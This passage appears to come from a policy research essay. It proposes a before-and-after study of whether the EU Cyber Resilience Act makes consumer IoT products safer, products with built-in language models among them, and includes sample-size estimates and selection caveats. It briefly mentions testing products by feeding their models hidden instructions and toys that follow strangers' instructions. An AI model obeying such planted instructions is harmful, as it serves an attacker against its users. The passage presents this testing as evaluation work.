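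Researchers are developing ways to test devices against legal requirements on a larger scale. According to *Large-Scale (Semi-)Automated Security Assessment of Consumer IoT Devices* (2025), the problem of checking compliance with the EU's security rules for wireless products was still "neither openly addressed nor solved". *CERTIoT-6G* (2026) describes a system that attacks devices over a mobile network and links each result to a specific requirement of the Cyber Resilience Act. An earlier system, COPSEC, probed devices on a home network and compared the results with security guidelines.

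None of the British compliance checks, the label experiments or the Mirai trial tested oversight of a language model inside a product, so we can't infer from them whether inspections would make a talking toy bear less likely to follow a stranger's instructions.

### A study that could find out

The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act don't begin until December 2027, which leaves a year to collect the "before" half of a useful comparison. Researchers could buy products with built-in models in the EU and elsewhere, attack them all in the same way, and repeat the exercise in 2029. They would then calculate:

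effect of the Act = (change inside the EU) − (change outside the EU)

Suppose testers can break into 40% of products both in the EU and elsewhere in 2027, and by 2029 the share has fallen to 20% in the EU and 35% elsewhere. The Act's estimated effect would be 15 percentage points of the EU's 20-point improvement, because products elsewhere improved by 5 points without it. Better attacks would affect this estimate less than one might expect, because the testers would use them on both groups.

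To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, the researchers would need about 300 products in each of the four groups, or 1,200 tests. If each test takes two weeks and each tester works 44 weeks a year, 20 testers would need about 2.7 years, so the researchers would have to automate most of the work. A system like the one in *CERTIoT-6G* could look for ordinary flaws. To test the language model, the testers could try a fixed set of hidden instructions on each product, then have skilled attackers spend the same number of hours on each one.

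Door cameras and speakers would suit this study better than toys. After the bans in New York and California and Amazon's removals, the toys left on sale in the United States in 2029 would be unrepresentative. The comparison also wouldn't measure the effect of all EU rules, because the older rules for wireless products already apply.

A bigger difficulty is that many makers sell the same camera everywhere. If they improve it for Europe, American buyers get the improvement too, and the study would underestimate the Act's effect. The researchers could add cameras whose makers don't sell in Europe, but those makers may be less careful to begin with. They should also count products that disappear from European shops, because buyers are safer when the worst cameras leave the market, even if no maker has improved anything.

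The study would measure the combined effect of the rules, the checks and the threat of fines. To learn whether an outside check improves security, researchers could compare products examined by a notified body with similar products that makers assessed themselves. But makers can often choose the type of assessment by deciding whether to follow the recognised standards, so this comparison has the same selection problem.

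The researchers would also need permission to attack the makers' servers, where several of the worst failures in talking toys occurred. Breaking into a company's server without consent is a crime in many countries, and the makers that agree to a test are likely to be the careful ones. A public authority could include such tests in its inspections of randomly chosen products, if it has the legal power to do so.
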